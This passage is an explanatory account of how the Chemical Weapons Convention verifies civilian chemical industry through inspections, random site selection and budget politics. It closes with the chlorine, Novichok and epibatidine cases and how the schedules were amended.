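A newly declared site above the inspection threshold must receive its first inspection within a year. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat chooses an unpredictable date and gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the site. The UK government telephones the company as soon as it receives the notice.

A team usually has two to four inspectors. British officials meet them at the airport and check their United Nations passports, their sealed equipment and their mandate, a document signed by the OPCW's Director-General that sets out the inspection's aims. The team must reach the site within 12 hours of arriving in the country. Its escorts are usually two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The escorts help the inspectors do their work, but also keep them within the mandate and protect the company's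 secrets. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an escort training manual from India's National Authority for the CWC, describes the same double role.

The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the factory makes its products, because companies do not declare this information. After a briefing of up to three hours from a company representative, and often a tour, they propose a plan for the inspection. They can then follow the thiodiglycol through the factory, from the delivery area and storage tanks along the pipes to the mixing vessels, and on to the warehouse and waste treatment. The treaty's list of areas they may inspect covers reaction vessels only from the outside. Inspectors may watch employees take inventory or draw samples, but they do not operate the equipment.

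Inspectors also visit places with no obvious connection to ink, such as disused plants, laboratories, first-aid rooms and fire stations. The British checklist for companies includes gas detectors, air filters and the medicines available on site. Safety equipment far beyond what ink production requires could be a sign that the site handles something much more poisonous.

During this first visit, the inspectors assess the risk that the site poses to the treaty, which determines how often and how thoroughly the OPCW will inspect it in future. They consider:

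- the toxicity of the scheduled chemical and of the products made with it;
- how much of the chemical the site usually stores;
- how much raw material for making the chemical it stores;
- how much of the chemical its plants could produce;
- how easily the site could start producing and storing toxic chemicals and filling containers with them.

Thiodiglycol is not very toxic, and the ink maker buys it instead of making it, so the company doesn't need the raw materials and has no production capacity to declare. The site's rating would probably depend most on how much thiodiglycol it stocks and how easily its equipment could be converted. A site with only mixing tanks should pose less risk than one with versatile reactors, even if both handle 12 tonnes a year. This assessment adds a second grading within Schedule 2, based on the individual site as well as the chemical.

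For later inspections, the OPCW uses an algorithm that takes account of the site's declarations and the date of its last inspection. British Schedule 2 sites have had an inspection every three or four years on average. The treaty allows at most two inspections a year at any site, not counting challenge inspections.

The inspectors also draft a facility agreement during the first visit. The OPCW and the government must conclude it within 90 days of the inspection, unless they agree that the site does not need one. The agreement follows a standard model and specifies the frequency, intensity and procedures of future inspections. According to India's National Authority for the CWC, it also sets the limits of the inspectors' access, so the two sides can discuss disputes over access to a laboratory before the next visit instead of during it.

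An inspection may last up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and the team then has up to 24 more hours to write its report. Inspectors could ask to work around the clock, but they try to keep to the site's normal working hours.

### Checking the records

After walking through the site, the inspectors turn to its records. At a Schedule 2 site, they check the previous three calendar years and the current year to date. Their main tool is a mass balance, which compares all the thiodiglycol that entered the site with all that left it or is still there:

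opening stock + amount made + amount bought = amount used + amount sold + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose the ink maker began the year with 1 tonne of thiodiglycol and bought 13 more. It blended 12 tonnes into ink and sent 0.2 tonnes away as waste, so it should have 1.8 tonnes left. If its tanks contain only 0.8 tonnes, the inspectors will want to know what happened to the missing tonne. Small gaps are normal because some liquid stays in the pipes and no scale is perfectly accurate.

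Inspectors compare the declared figures with production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stocktakes. Someone who changed only one figure would have to explain why the other documents disagreed. A complete set of false records could still agree with each other, so the method is strongest when inspectors can also compare the records with the physical stock. They may also be able to check imported thiodiglycol against the total that the exporting country reports sending.

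A Schedule 2 inspection is more like an audit than a search for hidden weapons. Much of it depends on documents the company already keeps for business reasons, and the treaty does not require a special meter on the factory's pipes.

### Sampling, trade secrets and managed access

The treaty also provides for sampling and analysis at Schedule 2 sites to check that no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present. The UK government says that inspectors use sampling only occasionally, mainly at Schedule 2 sites, although the treaty's wording makes it sound like a standard step.

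Employees take the samples while inspectors and escorts watch. Two extra inspectors usually join the team for this work, which requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space on or near the site. If there is no suitable laboratory nearby, the samples may go to one designated by the OPCW if the British authority agrees. The company can negotiate the arrangements, but the government cannot refuse the procedure.

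A sample of ink contains the ink's other ingredients as well as any scheduled chemical. A gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, a standard instrument for analyzing such samples, separates the mixture into its components and breaks each one into charged fragments. The masses of the fragments form a pattern that helps identify the component. An analyst who could see every pattern could learn a great deal about the ink's recipe.

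The operator can prevent this by restricting the software so that it compares the patterns only with a library of scheduled chemicals and related compounds and displays only the matches. The inspectors learn whether a chemical in the library is present but do not see the ink's other ingredients. If an unexpected match appears, the company may have to permit a fuller analysis to show that it is false.

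This restriction protects trade secrets, but it also means that a sample containing a poison missing from the library could come back clean.

Companies can also protect secrets through managed access, which lets a site hide sensitive items while giving inspectors what they need. The UK government lists several methods:

- removing unrelated papers from offices;
- covering equipment, displays or stores that have nothing to do with the inspection;
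- logging off unrelated computers;
- limiting the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area;
- letting inspectors choose one building, filing cabinet or set of documents at random, with unrelated confidential details removed.

The ink maker could, for instance, cover the names of other ingredients on a production record, but it could not sensibly cover the amount of thiodiglycol, which the inspectors need for the mass balance. It could also hide an unrelated research project, but would still have to show that the laboratory was not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, since routine use looks suspicious and leads to more questions.

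Inspectors focus on the declared plant. If they ask to see other parts of the site, they must be given access under the duty to clarify ambiguities and the facility agreement. Without an agreement, the rules of managed access apply. A company can therefore influence how inspectors see a building, but it cannot put most of its factory off limits by declaring one small workshop.

Further safeguards protect what the inspectors learn. The team locks and seals its workroom whenever it leaves. At the end of the visit, British officials check that the team has erased its computer drives and is not taking documents without the company's consent. Inside the OPCW, only staff who need commercially sensitive information may see it. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is generally a crime.

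### The final report and what it can establish

Within 24 hours of finishing their checks, the inspectors produce a preliminary report on their findings and the site's cooperation. The company and its escorts can correct mistakes and point out sensitive information before the inspectors and the government sign it. The OPCW issues a final report after the team discusses its findings with supervisors in The Hague. The UK government says this usually takes about two weeks, while the older manual by India's National Authority for the CWC gives 10 days. The government and the company can both comment on the final report.

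The OPCW puts discrepancies into three categories. The mildest covers minor errors, such as a wrong address, which the company usually corrects in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is a more serious problem, such as an undeclared plant or a badly inaccurate quantity, and may require the government to submit a new declaration. In the United States, the government sends the site a letter listing the matters the site must deal with, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

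The third category, an "uncertainty", means that the inspectors could not complete their verification. The company may have lacked the records for a mass balance or denied the access needed to confirm that the site was not producing Schedule 1 chemicals. Uncertainties are very rare, but one casts doubt on the whole country's compliance, and a British company that caused one could face prosecution. Because the inspectors do not have to prove that any thiodiglycol went into a weapon, much of the burden of proof falls on the site, and a company gains little by hiding a suspicious record instead of explaining it.

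A completed inspection that finds no problems is fairly strong evidence that the declared quantities match the company's records and present stock. It is weaker evidence that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. A few inspectors can examine only part of a large site in four days, often without taking samples, and they may not return for several years.

Inspectors can check for diversion only at the factory they inspect. They can show that the ink maker used its thiodiglycol in ink or sold it to a named customer, but they cannot tell from its books what the customer did next. A customer that processes more than 1 tonne a year must make its own declaration, but one that processes 800 kilograms appears only in national totals. An inspection also reveals little about what the factory's owners plan to do later, and routine inspections cannot reach a factory that has never declared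 its thiodiglycol.

### Sales to countries outside the convention

The ink maker may sell thiodiglycol to buyers in other states parties without the 30-day notice required for Schedule 1 chemicals. Once a year, its government reports the quantities exported to each country. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, and the rules for sales to them depend on the chemical's schedule.

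Unlike the Schedule 1 ban, the ban on transferring Schedule 2 chemicals to or from countries outside the treaty began after a three-year transition, on 29 April 2000. During the transition, the exporter's government had to obtain an end-use certificate from the receiving state. Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to countries outside the treaty with such a certificate. The receiving state must promise that buyers will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. It must also state the types and quantities of chemicals, their end uses, and the end users' names and addresses.

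The Schedule 2 ban has exceptions for products that contain only a low concentration of a listed chemical and for consumer goods packaged for retail sale. The company could not sell a drum of pure thiodiglycol to a textile dyer in Egypt, but it might be able to sell its finished ink there.

Two OPCW staff members, Johan Rautenbach and Vanya Kumar, write that these trade rules have helped prevent the spread of chemical weapons and encouraged countries to join the convention. A country that stays outside loses a lawful source of useful chemicals, which gives it a reason to join. But many other factors affect that decision, so the number of members alone is not enough to determine how much the trade rules contributed.

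To monitor trade between states parties, the Technical Secretariat compares the exports one country declares with the imports the other declares. Rautenbach and Kumar describe mismatches as a long-standing problem. Some countries lack laws that would let them collect the data, and traders and customs officers may not know the rules. Officials also confuse units of weight or treat mixtures differently, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. In 2008, states parties agreed that, for reporting purposes, "import" and "export" mean physical movement into or out of a country's territory, excluding goods in transit. When the figures still disagree, the Secretariat asks both governments to review them. Because mismatches have so many innocent causes, a mismatch alone is weak evidence that someone diverted a shipment, and a real diversion could look like a clerical error.

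## Choosing which ordinary chemical plants to inspect

Most chemical plants open to routine inspection make only Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, or unscheduled organic chemicals, such as acetone. These plants fall under the two lightest levels of the system. Inspectors must visit a newly declared site for thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, within a year if it is above the inspection threshold. No such deadline applies to acetone plants, and inspectors will never visit some of them. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat picks sites at the two lightest levels by a weighted lottery, with a yearly cap on visits to each country.

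### Plants and visits

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states parties in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Diplomats call them Article VI inspections, after the article of the convention that covers civilian chemistry.| Level | Inspections in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 5.5% |
| Schedule 2 | 49 | 24.5% |
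| Schedule 3 | 10 | 5% |
| Other chemical production facilities | 130 | 65% |

Schedule 3 sites number in the hundreds worldwide, while other chemical production facilities have numbered roughly 4,000 in recent years. With 130 inspections a year across 4,000 of these other plants, each has about a 3% chance of a visit in a given year, or one visit about every 30 years on average.

The fourth level also takes inspectors to countries they would otherwise have little reason to visit. More than 70 states parties sent the OPCW an updated list of fourth-level plants for 2024, according to its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Only 37 expected to have any declarable activity at Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 sites in 2026.

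Britain publishes figures for every year since the treaty took effect. At the two lightest levels, the number of British organisations declaring production fell by more than half between 1998 and 2025, from 153 to 66 for unscheduled organic chemicals and from 14 to none for Schedule 3 chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Nine organisations declared Schedule 2 activities in each of those two years.

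Inspections of ordinary plants started later than other inspections because the treaty postponed them until the fourth year after it entered into force. Britain received its first in 2003 and had received 93 by the end of 2025, compared with 48 Schedule 2 inspections and eight at Schedule 3 sites.

### The weighted lottery

Part IX of the Verification Annex requires the Secretariat to choose other chemical production facilities at random, for example with specially designed software. The draw is not a simple one in which every plant has the same chance. The treaty names three factors that should affect the odds:

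- an equitable geographical distribution of inspections;
- what the Secretariat knows about the plant site and its activities;
- proposals by states parties, on a basis that they still had to agree.

Schedule 3 sites go through a similar draw under Part VIII, but without the proposals. At both levels, a company cannot predict the date of its next inspection from its last, and a plant inspected last year may be inspected again.

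The second factor depends on the declarations, which contain little detail at this level. A company gives only the usual site details, the approximate number of plants and a broad range for their total output. If any of the plants make compounds of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the company also reports the number of those plants and their output range. It does not have to name every product or describe its reactors. The Secretariat must therefore judge from indirect signs how easily somebody could convert a plant to make a weapons agent.

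The Secretariat announced a revised selection method in 2007 and began using it in 2008. The method gave more weight to a plant's declared features, so that the plants most relevant to the convention would be selected more often. The Secretariat could make this change without waiting for governments to settle the third factor.

Governments never settled how they should present their proposals for which plants to inspect. The treaty required the Conference of the States Parties to decide this in the third year after entry into force, and gave a regional basis as one possibility. Britain's plan for "ad hoc inspections" had met much the same difficulty in 1989. A government that could raise the odds of a rival's plants being selected could send inspectors there without making an accusation or giving a reason, and several allied governments could do so together. If the proposals had only a slight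 effect on the selection, that danger would be small, but governments would gain little by making them.

### How the yearly cap works

The convention also limits how many inspections a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities combined, the limit is three plus 5% of the number of sites the country has declared in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum at 340 declared sites, and adding more sites does not raise it.

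The table shows a site's chance of inspection if inspectors reach the cap every year and every site is equally likely to be chosen. The yearly chance *p* is the cap divided by the number of sites, and the chance of at least one inspection in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Declared sites | Inspections allowed per year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
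| 10 | 3 | 30% | 97% |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 57% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 18% |

A plant in the country with 40 sites is more than six times as likely to be inspected in a given year as a plant in the country with 1,000, but the larger country has to host four times as many inspections. Both could complain that this is unfair, the smaller country because its companies face more scrutiny and the larger because its officials do more work. The treaty's phrase "equitable geographical distribution" does not settle whether equity means equal odds for plants or similar burdens for governments.

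The cap is awkward for verification because plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries are the least likely to be inspected, although those countries have the most capacity that could be misused. The effect is moderate at present inspection levels. If there were 4,000 plants in the world and the OPCW divided 130 visits strictly in proportion to the number of plants, a country with 1,000 plants would receive about 32 visits instead of the 20 allowed by the cap. The country with 40 would receive one or two, while the cap would allow five.

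The British figures suggest that some countries with medium-sized chemical industries receive as many visits as the treaty allows. If each declaring organisation had one site, Britain's cap was seven in 2015, 2016 and 2019, and six in 2024. Inspectors made that many visits at the two lightest levels in each of those years. In 2025 the cap was again six, but inspectors made only three visits. Some organisations may have several sites, which would raise the caps slightly.

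More than 70 countries declare ordinary plants, and most countries' caps start at three visits a year and rise with the size of the industry. Together, the caps would allow well over 200 visits a year at the two lightest levels. Inspectors made 140 in 2025, so the caps don't limit the worldwide total. Money and staff account for much of the difference, and governments decide every two years how much of each to provide.

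### The argument over 241 inspections

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year across all four levels. The pandemic reduced the number, and governments were slow to restore it. The budget they adopted in November 2023 (OPCW, 2023) set the total at 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. It called the reduction temporary and said governments expected to return to 241 in 2026.

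In the next budget, OPCW (2025), governments approved 210 inspections for 2026 and postponed the return to 241 until 2027. They also described the 2027 spending figures as preliminary and planned to review the organisation's finances during 2026.

India objected before the vote. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, the Indian delegation argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 inspections without any growth in its nominal budget. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, it called the higher figure a restoration of earlier practice, not an increase. It suggested that the OPCW could use funds left over from 2024 if money was short in 2027, and that it should look for savings in administration.

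The budget gives India's argument some support. From 2026 to 2027, the number of inspections rises by 31, or 15%, while spending rises by only about €1.3 million, or 1.6%, if two special funds are excluded from the 2026 total. Those funds, one for security and one for work in Syria, come to €2.2 million. With them included, total spending falls from €82.9 million in 2026 to €82.0 million in 2027.

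Britain also supported restoring the old total, as its ambassador, Chris Rampling, said in March 2026 in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The Council acted on the revised 2027 budget on 7 October, according to the date of its draft decision in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The proposal then went to the Conference of the States Parties, which met from 23 to 27 November and had changes to the 2027 budget on its agenda for the first afternoon, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

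At that conference Britain backed the revised budget and welcomed its return to 241 inspections, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The statement also notes that the Council had supported the proposal unanimously. By then there was little open opposition to the number, and the more serious problem was that the OPCW was running out of cash.

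### Unpaid contributions

States parties fund the OPCW through yearly contributions based on the United Nations scale, so a few large payers provide much of the money. On the conference's opening day, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that this was mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution for 2026.

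Dallafior put the shortfall at about €20 million and asked every division of the Secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of funds* (2026). The OPCW's reserve for late payments, the Working Capital Fund, has a target size of only €8 million to €9 million. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) that the reserve was already empty, that the shortage threatened inspections, and that the unpaid American share was about $17 million. Germany and Spain had made extra payments in November, but these were earmarked for specific purposes such as Syria and training and could not fill the gap in the general budget.

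In March, before the cash ran short, Dallafior's predecessor warned that the OPCW might not complete its 2026 industry inspections because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions on operations in several countries. By then inspectors had completed 45 of the 210 planned for the year, which was roughly on schedule. A December pause could still prevent a noticeable number of inspections, since inspectors made 46 visits, or about 15 a month, between the Council's October session and the end of 2025.

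These interruptions weaken deterrence as well as lowering the yearly total, because random selection deters cheating only if inspectors can visit any plant selected. When fighting or travel restrictions keep inspectors out of a country, the chance of inspection there falls to zero, and its government knows it. A public announcement that operations will stop in December has the same effect in every country for as long as the pause lasts.

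### What inspectors found in Britain

Inspectors visited Britain five times in 2025. Three visits were to plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. The other two were to government facilities at Porton Down. One is Britain's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, and the other stores and destroys old chemical weapons. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all five visits left no issues unresolved and that the OPCW praised the sites' cooperation.

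The inspectors used sampling and analysis at one of the three ordinary plants, as they had at an ordinary British plant in 2024. Sampling is unusual outside Schedule 2 sites, but two such cases in a row show that companies at the lightest level cannot assume inspectors will check only their paperwork.

A clean result at three plants reveals little about the other organisations that declared similar production, and it comes from a country with a well-staffed national authority that works with about 350 organisations a year. Two explanations matter most for judging the system: the plants may comply because inspectors might come, or because their owners never had any interest in weapons. Inspection records would look the same in both cases.

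Inspections of ordinary plants in Britain have also become less frequent. From 2015 to 2019, inspectors made 30 visits, equal to about 7% of the declaring organisations each year. From 2021 to 2025, they made 16, or about 4.5% a year. The pandemic explains part of the fall, since there was only one visit in 2022, but the 2025 rate was no higher than the 2021–2025 average.

### Late and missing declarations

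The lottery can select only plants that a government has declared. States parties must report the previous year's activities by 31 March. According to the OPCW, 66 states parties with something to declare and six with nothing to declare met the deadline for activities in 2025, compared with 69 and seven for activities in 2024.

The record for 2024 is more complete because late declarations have since come in. By 31 March 2026, 90 states parties had reported declarable activities for that year, 21 of them after the deadline. Ten of the 21 had reported by the end of April 2025, including Belgium, Iraq and Latvia, which were one day late. Indonesia and Kuwait, which both had ordinary chemical plants to declare, took much longer. Indonesia reported in August 2025 and Kuwait on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

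Governments are late much less often with the forecasts they must send for the stricter levels. Only two of the 37 states parties with Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 activities to forecast for 2026 missed the deadline, compared with 21 of 90 for past activities. The comparison is not quite fair, because the second group includes many countries with small industries and probably few officials who work on the treaty. But the fourth level brings those countries into the inspection system, and the quality of its lottery depends on them.

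Another 92 of the 193 states parties sent no declaration for 2024. Most of them probably have no large chemical industry, but some may have relevant plants and not have collected the figures. The Secretariat can ask these governments and check other countries' trade reports for signs of undeclared production, but it cannot include a plant in the draw for inspections if it doesn't know the plant exists.

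### Are the inspections at the right plants?

Critics of West Germany's "ad hoc checks" predicted in the 1980s that inspectors would visit thousands of irrelevant plants. The figures for 2025 seem to support them. Inspectors made 130 visits to plants covered because of their unscheduled products, and only 49 to sites that handle the riskier Schedule 2 chemicals. A plant that has made the same solvent for decades on one continuous production line is an unlikely place to find a nerve agent. If the budget can pay for only 200 visits, each visit to such a plant leaves one fewer for other sites.

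The number of visits exaggerates the imbalance, though. An inspection at an ordinary plant normally lasts no more than 24 hours, while one at a Schedule 2 site can last 96. The 130 shorter visits could take at most 3,120 hours on site, compared with about 4,700 for the 49 longer ones. Travel costs differ less, since a team flying to a distant country pays nearly the same airfare whether it stays one day or four.

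The main argument for the fourth level, which the Netherlands made during the negotiations, is that a versatile plant can be converted. A government that wanted to make weapons in secret would have good reason to avoid a declared Schedule 2 site, where inspectors check the records every few years. It might instead choose a plant that makes pesticides or pharmaceuticals in batches and changes products several times a year. Such a plant could comply fully today and still be better suited to making a weapons agent than many sites that handle scheduled chemicals.

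Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different plants. The fourth level includes both the old solvent line and the flexible pesticide plant, and the weighting determines how likely each is to be selected. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites, of which 100 are highly flexible, and receives its maximum of 20 inspections a year. In an equal draw, every site has a 2% chance of inspection each year. If the flexible sites have five times the weight of the rest, then with the same 20 inspections their chance rises to about 7% a year, or 52% over ten years, while the chance for the others falls only to about 1.4% a year.

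This is a good reason to keep the fourth level and improve the draw, as the 2008 revision began to do. But the Secretariat can give extra weight only to plants it recognises as flexible, and companies do not have to describe their reactors. A modest change to the declaration form, such as asking whether a plant makes several products with the same equipment, might improve the choice of sites more than the 31 inspections that governments argued about for three years. Companies would probably object that their answers would reveal how they work. Britain has called for "substantial reform" of verification at the treaty's next review conference, in 2028, where governments could take up the question.

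## Chlorine, Novichok agents and epibatidine: weapons the schedules did not list

Routine inspections take inspectors to factories that governments declare, where they find inks, solvents and plastics. The chemicals used in the best-known attacks since 2014 came from elsewhere. In Syria, government forces dropped chlorine on rebel towns. In Salisbury, England, attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed secretly by Soviet chemists. Five European governments believe that Russia killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog poison. None of these chemicals was on a schedule at the time, so these cases show how much the general ban can achieve without the lists.

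### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, under international pressure after a nerve agent attack that killed hundreds of people, according to *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020), a post on al-bab, a blog about the Arab world. International teams then removed the stockpile it declared. Reports of chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, and the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals. The mission had no authority to name the attackers, but a second body, the Investigation and Identification Team, began doing so in 2019.

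The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the northern town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that on 25 March a Syrian helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the town's hospital, affecting at least 30 people. Later reports blamed the Syrian air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. In Douma two cylinders hit residential buildings, and the gas killed 43 people whom the investigators identified.

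"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the team worked without Syria's cooperation. Assad's government denied every attack. Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the Douma findings, though the Director-General replied that they had known only part of the evidence. *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, the United Nations' summary of a Security Council meeting held a year after Assad's fall, records that Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of fabricating evidence and relying on "mock witnesses". It also records that Syria's new government promised to confront the legacy of the chemical programme. That government has reasons to blame its predecessor, but it has also given inspectors access that Assad's government refused.

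The Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon even though the schedules do not list it. A Syrian waterworks could lawfully keep cylinders of chlorine to purify drinking water, but dropping one from a helicopter onto a hospital serves no permitted purpose and so breaks Article I. Investigators had to establish that somebody had released chlorine to harm people, and then who had done it, although they did not need chlorine to be listed first.

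The OPCW's Executive Council treated the sarin and chlorine attacks alike. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind all three Ltamenah attacks, as HSToday reported, and protested that Syria had refused the investigators access. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties suspended Syria's voting rights, which the states parties have since restored.

### The Salisbury attack

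On 4 March 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Two police officers also fell ill. At the end of June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists, became ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) recounts the attack and the dispute that followed over the schedules.

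Britain accused Russia of the attack and charged two Russian intelligence officers. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia denies carrying out the attack or ever working on Novichoks. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, the OPCW sent experts at Britain's request and confirmed which agent the attackers had used. The OPCW did not say who was responsible.

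Western governments had known about these agents by the 1990s and had deliberately kept them out of the negotiations. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, they did so because a listing might have exposed intelligence sources and would have advertised a new class of nerve agents to anyone looking for one. But Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published the agents' structures in a book about ten years before the attack. By 2018, leaving them off Schedule 1 no longer hid them from a determined state, but inspectors still had no list entry to work with.

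### How governments changed Schedule 1

In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the schedules. Russia responded in November with a five-part proposal. Two parts covered a small selection of the chemicals in the Western proposal. A third added one more Novichok agent, and a fourth added two families of carbamates. These are nerve agents of a different chemical type, which the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth part covered a group of chemicals that some published sources had described as alternative structures for Novichoks.

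Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the procedure for changing the schedules. The table lists the steps beside the dates of the Western proposal, which come from Costanzi and Koblentz and from OPCW documents.

| Step | Time limit | Western proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A state party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who circulates it | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates its consequences for the treaty | 60 days after receipt | 14 December 2018 |
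| The Executive Council recommends approval or rejection | 90 days after receipt | Recommended approval on 14 January 2019 |
| Any state party may object to the recommendation | 90 days after receiving it | Russia objected in April 2019 |
| If there is an objection, the Conference decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after the Director-General notifies states parties of the approval | 7 June 2020 |

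If no state party objects within the 90 days, the Council's recommendation becomes final without a meeting or a vote, and no parliament has to ratify it. A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which can still adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

An ordinary amendment to the treaty is far harder to pass. A third of the states parties must support holding a special conference. There, a majority of all states parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. If the schedules had been subject to that procedure, Russia alone could have blocked the Western proposal.

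Russia used its objection to bargain. The Council had not recommended Russia's proposal because members disagreed over whether the fifth group met the guidelines for Schedule 1. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat had concluded that it did not. In April 2019 Russia suggested merging the two proposals, but the Western sponsors insisted on separate votes. Russia dropped the fifth group in September, which allowed both proposals to go forward.

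The Conference adopted the changes together, in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). They added four entries to Schedule 1 and were the first changes to any of the schedules since the treaty took effect. Richard Guthrie, who reported from the hall in CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), writes that the adoption took a few seconds and a single fall of the gavel, and that spontaneous applause followed.

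The Western proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. Without Russia's objection it could have taken about 360, because the Council's 90 days, the 90 days for objections and the final 180 days run one after another. A year is quick for a treaty with 193 members, and the extra eight months brought Russia's agreement and a wider list. But governments began the procedure only after an attack had given them a reason to use it.

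### What the new entries required

The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains how the change affected laboratories. From 7 June 2020, governments had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the newly listed chemicals. If an undeclared facility was already doing declarable work with them and meant to continue in 2021, its government had until 2 October 2020 to declare it. Inspectors would then visit as soon as possible. By the end of March 2021, governments also had to report what their facilities had done with the chemicals since 7 June 2020.

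The duties did not apply before that date. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a state that had already dismantled a facility did not have to declare it under the new entries. Their example is the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began in the 1970s. Russia announced in April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, that it would demolish the site.

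The amendment therefore could not produce a history of the Novichok programme. Article III should have produced one much earlier, because it separately requires every state party to declare the chemical weapons it owns. Any state that held Novichoks as weapons when it joined had to declare them then, whether or not the schedules listed them.

The new entries also failed to cover the next case. In August 2020, about ten weeks after they took effect, Navalny fell ill on a flight in Russia, and doctors later treated him in Berlin. OPCW experts took samples there at Germany's request and found a nerve agent that closely resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz had urged governments that April to list whole families of agents, because a narrow entry leaves out closely related agents.

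### Epibatidine and Navalny's death

Navalny survived the poisoning, returned to Russia and went to prison. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024, aged 47. Officials said he suddenly felt unwell on a walk and lost consciousness, and an official inquiry suggested a blood clot.

Navalny's widow, Yulia Navalnaya, said in September 2025 that samples from his body had left Russia and that laboratories in two countries had independently concluded that he had been poisoned. On 14 February 2026 Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that analyses had "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine in the samples. The UK Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) calls poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death. The five governments argue that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity because Navalny died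 in its custody. The Swedish government's version, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), adds that national laboratories did the analyses.

Epibatidine comes from the skin of a South American frog. Press.lv's *Навального отравили ядом эквадорской лягушки*, a Russian-language Latvian news report, says that scientists discovered it in 1974 and spent years trying to develop it as a painkiller because it relieves pain without causing addiction. They never found a safe dose. The general-purpose criterion allows a laboratory to study epibatidine as a possible medicine but prohibits anyone from using it to kill a prisoner.

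Russia rejected the accusation on the facts and the law. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said she would comment once the accusers produced test results and formulas. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's envoy to the OPCW, said that toxins fall under the Biological Weapons Convention and that the OPCW therefore cannot discuss them, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026).

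The legal argument is weak because the chemical convention also covers natural poisons, and lists ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1. A toxin can fall under both treaties, and the five governments accuse Russia of breaking both. If states parties accepted Tarabrin's reading, the case would move from a treaty with inspectors to one without them.

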